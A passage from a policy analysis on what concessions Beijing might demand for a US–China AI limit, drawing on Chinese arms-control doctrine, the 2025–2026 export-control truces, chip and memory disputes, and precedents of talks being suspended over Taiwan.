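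The hostility was mostly aimed at the containment Amodei had attached to his slowdown, so we can infer little from it about how Beijing would treat a slowdown without containment. Guo was also answering a businessman's essay, and a government has no reason to state its terms to someone who cannot grant them. Ten days later, at the White House, Xi said the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described this as some openness to setting boundaries, in contrast to Trump, who had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". That reading is a little generous, because Xi has been saying this for a long time.

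### The Geneva dialogue of 2024

Before 2026 the two governments had held only one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to it at their Woodside summit, but their governments described it differently. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Call with President Xi Jinping* (2024), published six weeks before Geneva, refers to "talks to address AI-related risks". The Chinese readout of the Woodside summit refers to government talks on AI, a description broad enough to include export controls.

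Chris McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that, in AI talks with China, the United States sent technical experts, who outlined the areas of greatest shared risk, while China sent diplomats "who complained about U.S. export controls on AI chips". McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that Beijing treats safety dialogues as a way to get technology it needs to catch up.

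McGuire's old job put him in a good position to know what happened, but he is also arguing for tighter controls and for keeping them out of any dialogue, and his account of Geneva supports that case. The complaint is easy to believe, since Chinese officials were making it everywhere else. His inference about motive is less certain, because diplomats would probably have repeated the government's standing objections whether or not anyone in Beijing expected chips in return.

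According to China's readout of the Lima meeting, both presidents considered the exchanges on AI candid and constructive. They also affirmed at Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which China agreed to while the chip controls were still in force. The Chinese foreign ministry's overview of the meeting lists AI among the common understandings and American "suppression" of Chinese technology among the differences.

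### What China asks of arms control

McGuire expects Beijing to treat any agreement to limit its AI capabilities as arms control. If he is right, its position on nuclear weapons is a useful guide to the terms it would want. The fullest recent statement of that position is the State Council Information Office's November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. It covers only military uses of AI and contains no position on training caps, so everything below about compute is extrapolated from Chinese doctrine and is not Beijing's stated position.

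#### The stronger side cuts first

China wants the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals to make "drastic and substantive reductions" before anyone else, and it wants these cuts to be verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. The other nuclear states would join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe", but the white paper does not define those conditions.

If the United States had 100 units of AI compute and China had 10 (invented numbers), cutting both by half would leave them with 50 and 5. The American advantage would still be ten to one, as it would under a freeze. Under the Chinese formula, the United States would have to cut a long way towards 10 before China joined the talks. The real gap may be wider in some respects. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power this year as American firms.

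A ceiling on the size of each training run would suit Beijing better than a limit on total compute, because it stops whoever reaches it first. McGuire estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States. If so, a cap set at the current frontier would stop American developers immediately, while Chinese developers could continue for about eight more months. The United States would make the first sacrifice without the treaty having to say so. Washington would notice this and might reasonably ask for something in exchange.

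Irreversibility is harder to apply to AI. Workers can dismantle a warhead, but a company that halts a training run keeps its chips and can start again the same day. If Beijing applied its nuclear standard literally, it would ask the United States to dismantle chips or put them permanently under someone else's control.

In its white paper, Beijing complains that "a certain country", plainly the United States, withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, two agreements that Washington had made with Moscow. Chinese negotiators would therefore presumably want something that a later president could not easily take back, which rules out an export licence.

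Beijing may also demand that others cut first so that it can stay out of reductions while it builds. China's nuclear forces have been growing quickly, and the 2025 paper was its first statement of nuclear policy since that expansion became public, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*. The demand gives no date or level at which China would follow. Beijing could do the same with AI, putting off a limit until its developers had caught up. An American negotiator would therefore want China to say in advance what level of American restraint would be enough.

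#### Limits must not preserve an advantage

In the white paper, China says that nuclear reductions should leave every country with "undiminished security" and lead to balance at a lower level. It opposes double standards and accuses Washington of seeking absolute strategic superiority. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think the Soviet Union declined partly because it made concessions to Washington.

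An equal cap on training runs would fail this test if US export controls stayed in place, because China would still have far fewer chips for training and running its models. Xi's complaint in Lima about a country that blocks another's development to stay ahead would apply almost word for word to such a treaty.

To correct the imbalance, Beijing could ask Washington to relax the controls, cut its own stock of chips, or accept a limit on how much computation each country uses to run its models. Nothing in Chinese doctrine makes one of these options preferable to the others. The demand for balance is therefore a demand for chips only if Washington would rather sell chips than give up some of its own.

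Exemptions would cause similar trouble. If the treaty let American defence laboratories train above the ceiling for national security, China would call it a double standard and probably ask for the same exemption. With both exemptions, the cap would limit companies but not military development.

#### Peaceful technology flows freely

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections, and in return they may acquire civilian nuclear technology. China wants this principle to apply to science and technology in general. In the white paper, it opposes using export controls "as a tool for decoupling" and defends the right of developing countries, among which it counts itself, to use technology for peaceful purposes.

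Beijing took the argument to the UN in 2021 with a draft resolution that had 26 other sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan and Cuba (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021). The UN General Assembly then adopted resolution 76/234, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021). According to the white paper, it affirms an inalienable right to the fullest possible exchange of technology, equipment and materials for peaceful purposes, and calls for an end to undue restrictions on developing countries. The resolution does not oblige Washington to change its export rules.

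The UN General Assembly passed the resolution by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. China says it received "broad support", though more countries voted against it or abstained than voted for it. The Assembly adopted a follow-up in December 2022 and, by the Chinese account, another at its 79th session, both with an overwhelming majority. The principle evidently has support among developing countries, but many governments don't accept China's version of it.

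This is the part of Chinese arms control doctrine that bears most directly on chips. Suppose China signs a compute cap and lets inspectors into its data centres, and they confirm that nobody is training above the limit. A Chinese negotiator could then argue that every inspected chip is in peaceful use, so the United States no longer has grounds to withhold it. On this reasoning, access to chips is part of what a country gets for accepting inspection, as access to reactors is under the nuclear treaty, and Beijing wouldn't have to present it as a separate trade concession.

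Washington could reasonably reply that a training cap would not stop an army from using models below the limit to pick targets or break into networks, and Biden's objection at Woodside was to military use of any kind. Uranium enriched for a power station also differs measurably from uranium for a bomb, whereas the same AI processor can be used to design a drug or a cyberattack. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor how the chips are used for as long as they last.

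The demand for free exchange would be awkward for China too. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* calls for developers to make AI technologies public on open-source terms. But no government can recall a model's weights once a company has published them, so a serious limit on capability would probably have to restrict the open release of models near that limit. Beijing would then have to qualify a demand it has been making since 2023.

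Still, China does accept controls under some conditions. It belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, and the white paper discusses China's own export control laws at length. China says it prefers controls that are negotiated multilaterally and apply to everyone. Plan A's proposal for the two governments to decide jointly who receives AI chips would be much easier to defend in these terms than a list that Washington writes alone.

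#### Inspectors and the United Nations

China treats inspection differently for chemical and nuclear weapons. According to the white paper, it had received 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial facilities. It claims to have received more inspections than any other member. For nuclear weapons, it holds that transparency should be voluntary and that openness about intentions and policies matters most.

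Data centres could fall under either approach. Most are civilian businesses, like the chemical plants, but the models inside them increasingly have military value. Beijing would probably be more willing to admit inspectors if the same rules applied to American data centres and the inspectors came from an international body. The figures for chemical inspections show only that China can tolerate foreign inspectors in its factories, not whether it would be candid about a secret computing site.

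China also wants arms control to run through the UN, and rejects attempts to replace it. This need not prevent a bilateral deal, because China has signed an agreement with Russia to notify each other of missile launches and already discusses AI directly with Washington. Beijing might ask for the UN to endorse the result, or for developing countries to have a say in it, and either would be a smaller concession for Washington than one on chips.

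### Is lifting the controls a condition?

None of these statements, from Woodside to Guo's reply in September 2026, makes China's acceptance of AI limits conditional on the US lifting its controls. The white paper comes closest in a passage on military AI, where China supports an international governance framework and, two sentences later, says it is dedicated to eliminating "deliberately created sci-tech barriers". But the passage does not make China's support for the framework conditional on the removal of those barriers.

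China's conduct points to a standing grievance. Xi complained about the controls at Woodside and agreed to AI talks at the same meeting. He called development a red line in Lima and affirmed human control of nuclear decisions there too. In 2026 China joined an AI dialogue and an incident channel with the controls still in place. When the Commerce Department restricted remote access to chips on 16 November, Xi met Trump anyway three days later. If an end to new controls were a precondition for talking, that would have been a natural moment to stop. (If it turns out that Beijing called off the AI round due on 27 November, this argument would be weaker.)

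But Beijing gave up little in any of these agreements, so it had little reason to hold out for chips. The dialogue and the incident channel limit nothing, and no sensible government wants software to launch its missiles on its own. McGuire similarly argues, from the American side, that the nuclear understanding is no template for an agreement that would constrain China's AI development. China's willingness to talk without relief is therefore very weak evidence of whether it would sign a cap without relief.

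A cap would also be harder for Xi to defend at home. He can now blame Washington for holding China back. If he signed a limit while the controls remained, he would be helping to hold it back himself, after years of telling the Chinese people that nobody may take away their right to development. Repeating the complaint also makes it politically harder for him to drop.

Most plausibly, the complaint is a grievance while the two sides are only talking, and would become a demand once they began to negotiate a real limit. This inference could be wrong in two ways. Chinese leaders might become frightened enough of AI to sign without relief from the controls. Or they might not want a limit on any terms, in which case the controls are a convenient reason to refuse, and they still wouldn't sign if the controls were lifted. McGuire leans towards the second view, at least for as long as Beijing believes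 it can catch up. Public statements can't settle the matter, because Chinese officials would say the same things in every case.

These demands also do not specify how much relief would be enough. Xi wanted "tangible steps" at Woodside but did not say which. He could have meant a few more licences for second-tier chips, the removal of some companies from a blacklist, or an end to the restrictions on chipmaking equipment. These differ enormously in value to China and in risk to the United States.

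## What has Beijing traded for relief from export controls and blacklists?

Beijing's bargains with Washington are better evidence of which export controls it most wants removed than its statements are, because it had to give something up in those bargains and can complain without conceding anything. The most important bargain is the trade truce of October 2025.

### The exchange of autumn 2025

The United States and China had been raising tariffs and tightening export controls against each other since April. In *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, an analysis for the Asia Society, Kelly and Hirson describe a first clash over technology in May, when Washington warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's chips violated US export rules and Beijing responded by tightening its licensing of rare earth exports.

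A bigger clash began in September, when the US Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions of its blacklist, the Entity List, to the subsidiaries of listed firms. The rule covered many more Chinese companies. In October China replied with sweeping new licensing rules for rare earths. China's restrictions on rare earths and the magnets made from them shut down key production lines in the United States and Europe, according to Kelly and Hirson, who think this forced Trump to negotiate.

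Washington threatened to escalate further, but on 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce. They extended a pause on tariffs by a year. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, and Beijing suspended its new rare earth controls.

At Busan, each government suspended an export-control measure that was only weeks old. Beijing used its strongest leverage to stop a new restriction and got no relief from the older controls on chips, memory and chipmaking equipment. We don't know what else China asked for, so this outcome may reflect what Washington would accept more than what Beijing wanted. Each side also gave up little by suspending a measure it had just introduced, whereas a binding AI limit could require China to give up a great deal.

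NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*, a Bloomberg report, describes the tacit understanding that has sustained the truce since. Washington holds off on new technology restrictions, and China keeps exporting critical minerals. Because the understanding is tacit, no agreed text defines a "new" restriction, so each government can decide for itself when the other has broken it.

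### The minerals China can withhold

The truce now runs to 10 January 2027, when the tariff relief and China's pause on its new rare earth controls both expire. Beijing also has an older set of restrictions in reserve. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for the Biden administration's wider chip controls. Manufacturers use these materials in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. The ban also covers superhard materials, and China tightened its checks on who buys its graphite and why, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

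After Busan, Beijing suspended the ban for a year, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Kelly and Hirson's account of the Busan terms includes no reversal of the chip controls that had provoked the ban. So Beijing again accepted less than the removal of the controls it was retaliating against.

China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony in 2025, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It was also the leading producer of germanium metal, though the agency gave no figure. An American company cut off from Chinese supplies could look for antimony elsewhere but would find almost no other source of gallium.

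This leverage may not last. In October 2025 Bessent promised to reduce American dependence on Chinese rare earths within 18 to 24 months, and in November 2026 Trump said the United States would have everything it needs in ten months. Both deadlines fall in 2027, and both may be optimistic. China is also trying to end its dependence on American technology, and Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told NDTV Profit that its priority is to do so within two to three years. If either country succeeds well before the other, the exchange of minerals for restraint on chips will stop making sense. The terms Beijing accepted in 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to an AI treaty negotiated in, say, 2029.

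China also offers purchases in exchange for relief. On the day it extended the minerals suspension, a China Southern Airlines subsidiary announced an order for 50 Boeing jets, which helped meet a pledge from the May summit. Kelly and Hirson expected Beijing to offer such purchases readily as long as they did not undermine Xi's drive for self-reliance.

### The request for memory

In August 2025, during tariff negotiations between the United States and China, the Financial Times reported that Beijing wanted looser export controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Chinese officials had told this to experts in Washington, according to a Reuters summary of the report on TechCentral. The Financial Times cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and neither government immediately commented.

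Huawei could use imported memory to build its own processors, whereas a Chinese company that buys an Nvidia processor gets one finished product. The Financial Times reported that China was worried about the memory controls because they were holding back Huawei's AI chips. One insider told the paper that relaxing them would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC", as quoted in Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025).

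This is the most specific evidence we have of what Beijing wants, but it comes from a single anonymously sourced report. Officials who talk to think-tank experts may be testing a reaction, and they can deny having made a demand. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that Chinese companies have since made progress on this kind of memory, which may make the request less urgent.

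Beijing didn't get the memory at Busan. A few weeks later Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a finished chip.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The tacit bargain faced its hardest test when the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting it in such centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips.

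The rule requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced American chips to get a licence if they know that the data centre housing them will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of a chip's power. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked sites, because the department adds the sites' capacity together.

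The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting them to a large Chinese customer, it needs American permission for the change of use, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now also need licences, unless the buyer is an American company. But Chinese companies may still rent computing power inside the United States, and the rule exempts systems that recommend videos or products to users.

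The next day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with the rule, which it said departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state," according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

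By contrast, BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the rule was meant to stop companies from circumventing "existing restrictions", which implies that it adds nothing new. That is hard to accept, because the rule requires licences for five more countries and applies to chips already installed abroad. But Chinese companies were clearly using rented chips to get around a control on imports, so the American position has some merit.

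On 24 November, a week after its threat, the commerce ministry extended the minerals suspension, which was due to lapse three days later. Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, but that Beijing still had "many options", according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the dispute separate from the truce, and would still have a "re-escalation switch" if Washington's next move on chips went further.

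The timing suggests that this extension is weak evidence that Beijing cares less about new controls than it claims. The first suspension of the minerals ban lasted a year, but this extension lasts two months. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That period ends on 17 February, after both of the truce's January deadlines. Beijing can therefore wait to see how strictly Washington will enforce the rule and still retaliate before existing data centres feel its full effect. Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a fight, with a Communist Party leadership congress due in 2027.

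On 1 December the commerce ministry listed what it sees as American breaches since Busan. According to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*, the list includes more than 20 measures by the Federal Communications Commission, the remote-access rule, sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, proposed rules on American investment in China, and further additions to sanctions lists. The ministry urged Washington to "stop introducing" such measures. In June it had told the United States to correct its practices and end its discriminatory measures, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). In December it asked only for a halt, which is closer to what Beijing obtained at Busan.

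### Are finished chips losing their value?

The United States has already tried offering finished chips. In January 2026, after Trump's announcement, the Commerce Department began considering H200 licences case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists several conditions on the licences. Sales to China could not exceed half of sales to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Washington charged a 25 per cent tariff on them as they passed through the United States. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

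It is unclear how much Beijing had wanted the licensing arrangement. *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, a Reuters report published by Republic World, says Washington and Beijing negotiated it, but adds that it followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Either way, Beijing then blocked most of the chips. By early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while the Chinese government withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. In July, the technology publication The Information had reported that China might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, and that officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors to run trained models. Nvidia told American regulators in August that the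 Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it stopped shipping them without explaining why.

Chinese firms do want H200s, so Bessent's remark that they were ordering few could mislead. By the end of October, an unofficial seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. CNA reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that they can buy legally, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. But the Chinese government would be the one signing a treaty, and it has been turning away chips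 that its companies would buy.

The government wants to keep a market for domestic suppliers. Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, says it has told data centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers and chip factories to buy half their tools at home. He says China is hedging by building its own chip industry while its companies use American chips for the most demanding work. That industry is still small. Bresnick cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, equivalent to less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity its American competitors will produce.

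Chinese analysts are more confident about inference. Chen Jing told Global Times that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already handle many tasks in inference, which he considers the H200's main strength. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* also quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who thinks a long halt in Nvidia's shipments would speed up the switch to domestic chips. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in playing down the damage from American controls, but these claims match what the government is telling companies to do.

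In October 2026 Beijing also proposed controls on its own AI exports. The draft list covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to the American broadcaster KSL. China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. It could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. At least two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, already exceed that size.

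The draft shows that Beijing thinks it has AI worth withholding, but it is weak evidence that American chips have lost their value, since a government can guard its own models and still want foreign chips. The draft may matter more as something to trade. In 2025 China introduced rare earth controls and then suspended them in return for the suspension of an American rule, and it could do the same with this list. The commerce ministry justified the draft partly as a way of "ensuring that AI remains under human control", so Beijing might offer to coordinate such controls with Washington as part of an AI agreement.

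### A likely order of requests

The table ranks what Beijing would probably ask for, starting with the request it would press hardest.

| Likely request | What supports it | Evidence or inference? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No new controls | The Busan exchange; the ministry's protests in November and December 2026 | Evidence |
| 2. Chipmaking equipment | China's dependence on foreign tools; warnings about the MATCH Act | Mostly inference |
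| 3. High-bandwidth memory | The reported request of August 2025 | Evidence for the request, inference for its rank |
| 4. Removal from blacklists | Complaints about new listings; the deal over the Affiliates Rule | Mostly inference |
| 5. Cloud access | Protests against the remote-access rule; forecasts of Chinese rentals | Evidence that it matters, inference for its rank |
| 6. Finished chips | Beijing's own limits on H200 imports | Evidence for the low rank |

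The top ranking, for a halt to additional export controls, is the most certain. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". Beijing would probably require a halt before serious talks as well as in the final deal, though the Shenzhen summit suggests that it would enforce this requirement loosely.

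A president would struggle to guarantee such a halt, because Congress decides whether to pass the MATCH Act, the bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Global Times reported that Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, expects legislation on chip exports to have support from both parties in the next Congress. Beijing might therefore ask Trump to promise a veto, but Congress could override it, and the promise would not bind his successor.

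Stopping the MATCH Act would only preserve the equipment sales that China is still allowed. Beijing would probably also want Washington to relax existing equipment controls, though there is no public report that it has asked for this. Equipment ranks second because it would relieve the more basic shortage, and a lithography machine can make chips for years, while a shipment of memory supplies only one batch of processors. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom analyst, told Global Times that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck. Bresnick agrees and says Chinese companies have to make AI chips on older tools by a highly inefficient process.

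On direct evidence alone, memory would rank above equipment. It would also be easier to get. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate in June that equipment controls were crucial to keeping America's technological edge, according to The Korea Times, and allied countries have their own equipment restrictions that Washington cannot lift. Beijing might open by asking for equipment and settle for memory. But Kelly and Hirson warn that relaxing memory controls would make it harder for Washington to persuade allies to keep restricting related equipment.

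Removing companies from blacklists is simpler for the US government, because the Commerce Department runs the Entity List and can change it without a vote in Congress. At Busan, Beijing bargained over the list's extension to subsidiaries, and the companies already listed stayed on it. A company that comes off the list still needs a licence to buy the most advanced chips, so removal helps less than it seems to. Removal would be a major concession if it covered Huawei, but mostly symbolic if it covered only a dozen obscure suppliers.

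Cloud access could deserve a higher place because Chinese companies were expected to rent so much computing power. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. But rented chips leave China as dependent on Washington as imported ones do, and they don't help Huawei. Cloud access belongs above finished chips because Beijing protested when Washington restricted rentals, whereas Beijing itself restricted H200 imports.

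Finished chips rank low because of how Beijing has treated the H200, but it might want a better chip more. Trump told Fox News that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips might go on sale to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the best, CNA reported. An offer to sell them now would be worth much more to Beijing, especially for training AI models.

An AI treaty that capped training runs could itself change the order of Beijing's demands, because China would then need a large number of chips more than it needed the best ones. It could import them quickly or make its own, which would be slower but more secure. Its handling of the H200 suggests that it would rather make them, for which it needs equipment and memory.

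## Would Taiwan be part of the price?

Washington could meet most of Beijing's requests on chips by rewriting its own regulations. A concession on Taiwan would be much more serious. China claims the self-governing island as its territory, Taiwan's government rejects the claim, and the United States is the island's main arms supplier.

Beijing could offer to sign a limit on AI in return for a change in American policy on Taiwan, such as an end to arms sales. It could also make Taiwan a precondition, leaving the talks whenever Washington sold arms to Taiwan or sent senior officials there. Or the two governments could keep Taiwan out of the AI talks and go on arguing about it elsewhere. All three have precedents, but Beijing has made Taiwan a precondition for talks far more often than it has offered a deal in return for a change in American policy on the island.

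### When Beijing asked for a change of policy

Washington made its largest concessions on Taiwan in exchange for diplomatic relations with China. In the 1970s Beijing insisted that the United States break off official relations with Taipei, withdraw its troops from the island and end its defence treaty with Taiwan. President Jimmy Carter accepted all three terms in December 1978. Beijing also wanted the United States to stop selling arms to Taiwan, but Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, agreed to establish relations without that concession.

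China returned to the issue of arms sales to Taiwan in 1981, demanding a date by which they would end and threatening to downgrade relations. In the communiqué of 17 August 1982, the United States said that its sales would not exceed recent levels in quality or quantity and that it intended to reduce them gradually, but it never agreed to an end date. In the same document, China described peaceful reunification as its fundamental policy. President Ronald Reagan wrote in a confidential memo that any reduction depended on China's commitment to a peaceful solution, and he gave Taipei six assurances, including that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing on arms sales. China has accused Washington of breaking the communiqué ever since, so it has good reason to distrust another loosely worded promise.

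Beijing got firmer promises from weaker governments. It downgraded relations with the Netherlands in 1981 over the sale of two submarines to Taiwan, and restored them in 1984 after the Dutch promised not to approve any more such sales. France made a similar promise in 1994, after selling Taiwan fighter jets.

In October 2002 Jiang Zemin, then China's president, visited George W. Bush at his ranch in Crawford, Texas, and reportedly offered to freeze or reduce the missiles China had deployed against Taiwan if the United States restrained its arms sales to Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service described the offer as vague, and Bush did not take it up. This is the clearest case of Beijing offering something concrete for restraint on arms sales, but both halves of the exchange concerned Taiwan's security, so it is weak evidence that Beijing would trade a concession on AI for one on Taiwan.

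### When Beijing walked out

China has cut off talks or cooperation over Taiwan many times. The table lists the main cases since 1990.

| Trigger | What Beijing stopped | For how long | What restarted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1992: sale of 150 F-16 fighters | Its part in five-power talks on arms sales to the Middle East | Permanently | Nothing; the talks never resumed |
| October 2008: $6.5 billion arms package | Military exchanges | Nearly five months | Defence talks in February 2009, after Barack Obama took office |
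| January 2010: $6.4 billion arms package | Military exchanges and arms-control consultations | Nearly nine months for the first military talks | A thaw before President Hu Jintao's state visit in January 2011 |
| August 2022: visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House | Three military channels, climate talks, and cooperation on drugs, crime and migrants | About three months for climate; 17 to 25 months for the military channels | The Bali summit of 2022 for climate; the Woodside summit of 2023 for military talks and drugs |
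| July 2024: continued arms sales | Consultations on arms control and non-proliferation | At least until Joe Biden left office in January 2025 | No further round under Biden |

The 1992 case is the most worrying precedent for an AI limit. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council had been discussing restraint in arms sales to the Middle East since 1991, and China abandoned the effort over the US sale of F-16s to Taiwan, which had nothing to do with the region. It may have welcomed the excuse, since it was a keen arms exporter. Washington later concluded that China had also sent missile parts to Pakistan in late 1992, despite promising to follow international export guidelines. Some analysts see the shipment as further retaliation for the F-16s. China denied breaking its promise.

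Two days after Pelosi left Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing announced that it was suspending cooperation with Washington on drugs and other issues over her visit. Beijing later resumed the work on drugs in exchange for the removal of a Chinese police forensics institute from the Entity List, without any change in Washington's Taiwan policy.

China suspended arms-control consultations with the United States in July 2024, after only one round, held in November 2023. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged the atmosphere for another round. But Xi and Biden still agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima, four months after the suspension.

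Visits can disrupt talks just as arms sales can. In 1995 China suspended talks on missile exports and nuclear energy after Washington let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit his old university. A negotiator working on an AI limit would therefore have to worry about trips to Taiwan by members of Congress, which the president does not control.

Beijing has been selective about what it cuts off over Taiwan, though. In 2022 it cut cooperation that Washington wanted, such as military contacts and work against drug trafficking, but left trade with the United States alone. The current AI dialogue runs under the trade mechanism, which may protect it. The AI incident channel looks more exposed because it resembles the military channels, which Beijing cut when the risk of an accident was highest. International inspectors kept visiting Chinese chemical plants throughout these years, under a treaty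 with nearly 200 members. An AI limit signed by many countries might therefore survive a dispute over Taiwan better than a bilateral one.

### What the presidents said in 2026

Xi raised Taiwan at all three of this year's summits. In Beijing on 14 May, he warned Trump that mishandling the issue would lead to "clashes and even conflicts" and endanger the whole relationship, according to the Chinese readout in the Henan government's *Xi holds talks with Trump in Beijing* (2026). *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found the warnings largely consistent with China's earlier statements.

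Xi was more specific at the White House on 24 September. He hoped that the United States would "adhere to the correct position of opposing 'Taiwan independence'", according to the Chinese statement quoted in The Tribune's *Xi Jinping urges US to oppose 'Taiwan Independence'*. Washington usually says that it "does not support" independence. Opposing it implies actively trying to contain those whom Beijing regards as independence supporters, Jennifer Welch of Bloomberg Economics, a former White House official for China and Taiwan, said in The Straits Times' *China's Xi presses Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in stark call*. She added that China would use the new wording to undermine Taiwan's confidence in the United States. China could also use a supposed move towards independence as a pretext for conflict and remind Washington that it had opposed such moves, Jeremy Chan of the consultancy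 Eurasia Group said in The Straits Times' *Taiwan cries foul after Xi presses Trump to change stance on island*.

Xi had made the same request to Biden in November 2024, and China made it privately to the Trump administration in 2025, as Gan and Jiang reported in *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*. Repeating it publicly at a White House summit suggests Beijing thought Trump might agree.

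He doesn't appear to have done so. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the United States to do the right thing on Taiwan, and Trump replied that Washington "does not support" independence, according to the Chinese account. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* noted that this was the old wording and that the White House had issued no readout. Even so, Beijing may have gained a little by hearing it from the president, because the State Department had removed that wording from its Taiwan fact sheet in February 2025.

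American accounts of the first two summits do not mention Taiwan. The White House left it out of its May readout, according to CBS News, and out of the fact sheet that followed, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals*. The September fact sheet also omitted it, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The American ambassador to Beijing said that US policy on Taiwan had not changed, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

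After an AI agreement, China could publish an account in which American restraint on Taiwan was part of the understanding, while Washington published one in which Taiwan never came up. Each government could then accuse the other of bad faith the next time the United States sold arms to Taiwan.

Beijing has already begun to connect Taiwan to cooperation in general. In September Xi said that handling Taiwan with caution would "lay a solid foundation for China-U.S. strategic cooperation". Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Xi was trying to attach opposition to independence to "constructive strategic stability", the slogan from the May summit. After Shenzhen, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said that Taiwan bears directly on strategic stability, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two readouts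 deal with AI separately, and neither makes the AI dialogue conditional on Taiwan. But if AI limits became part of strategic stability, Beijing could argue that they too depend on Taiwan.

### The arms package on hold

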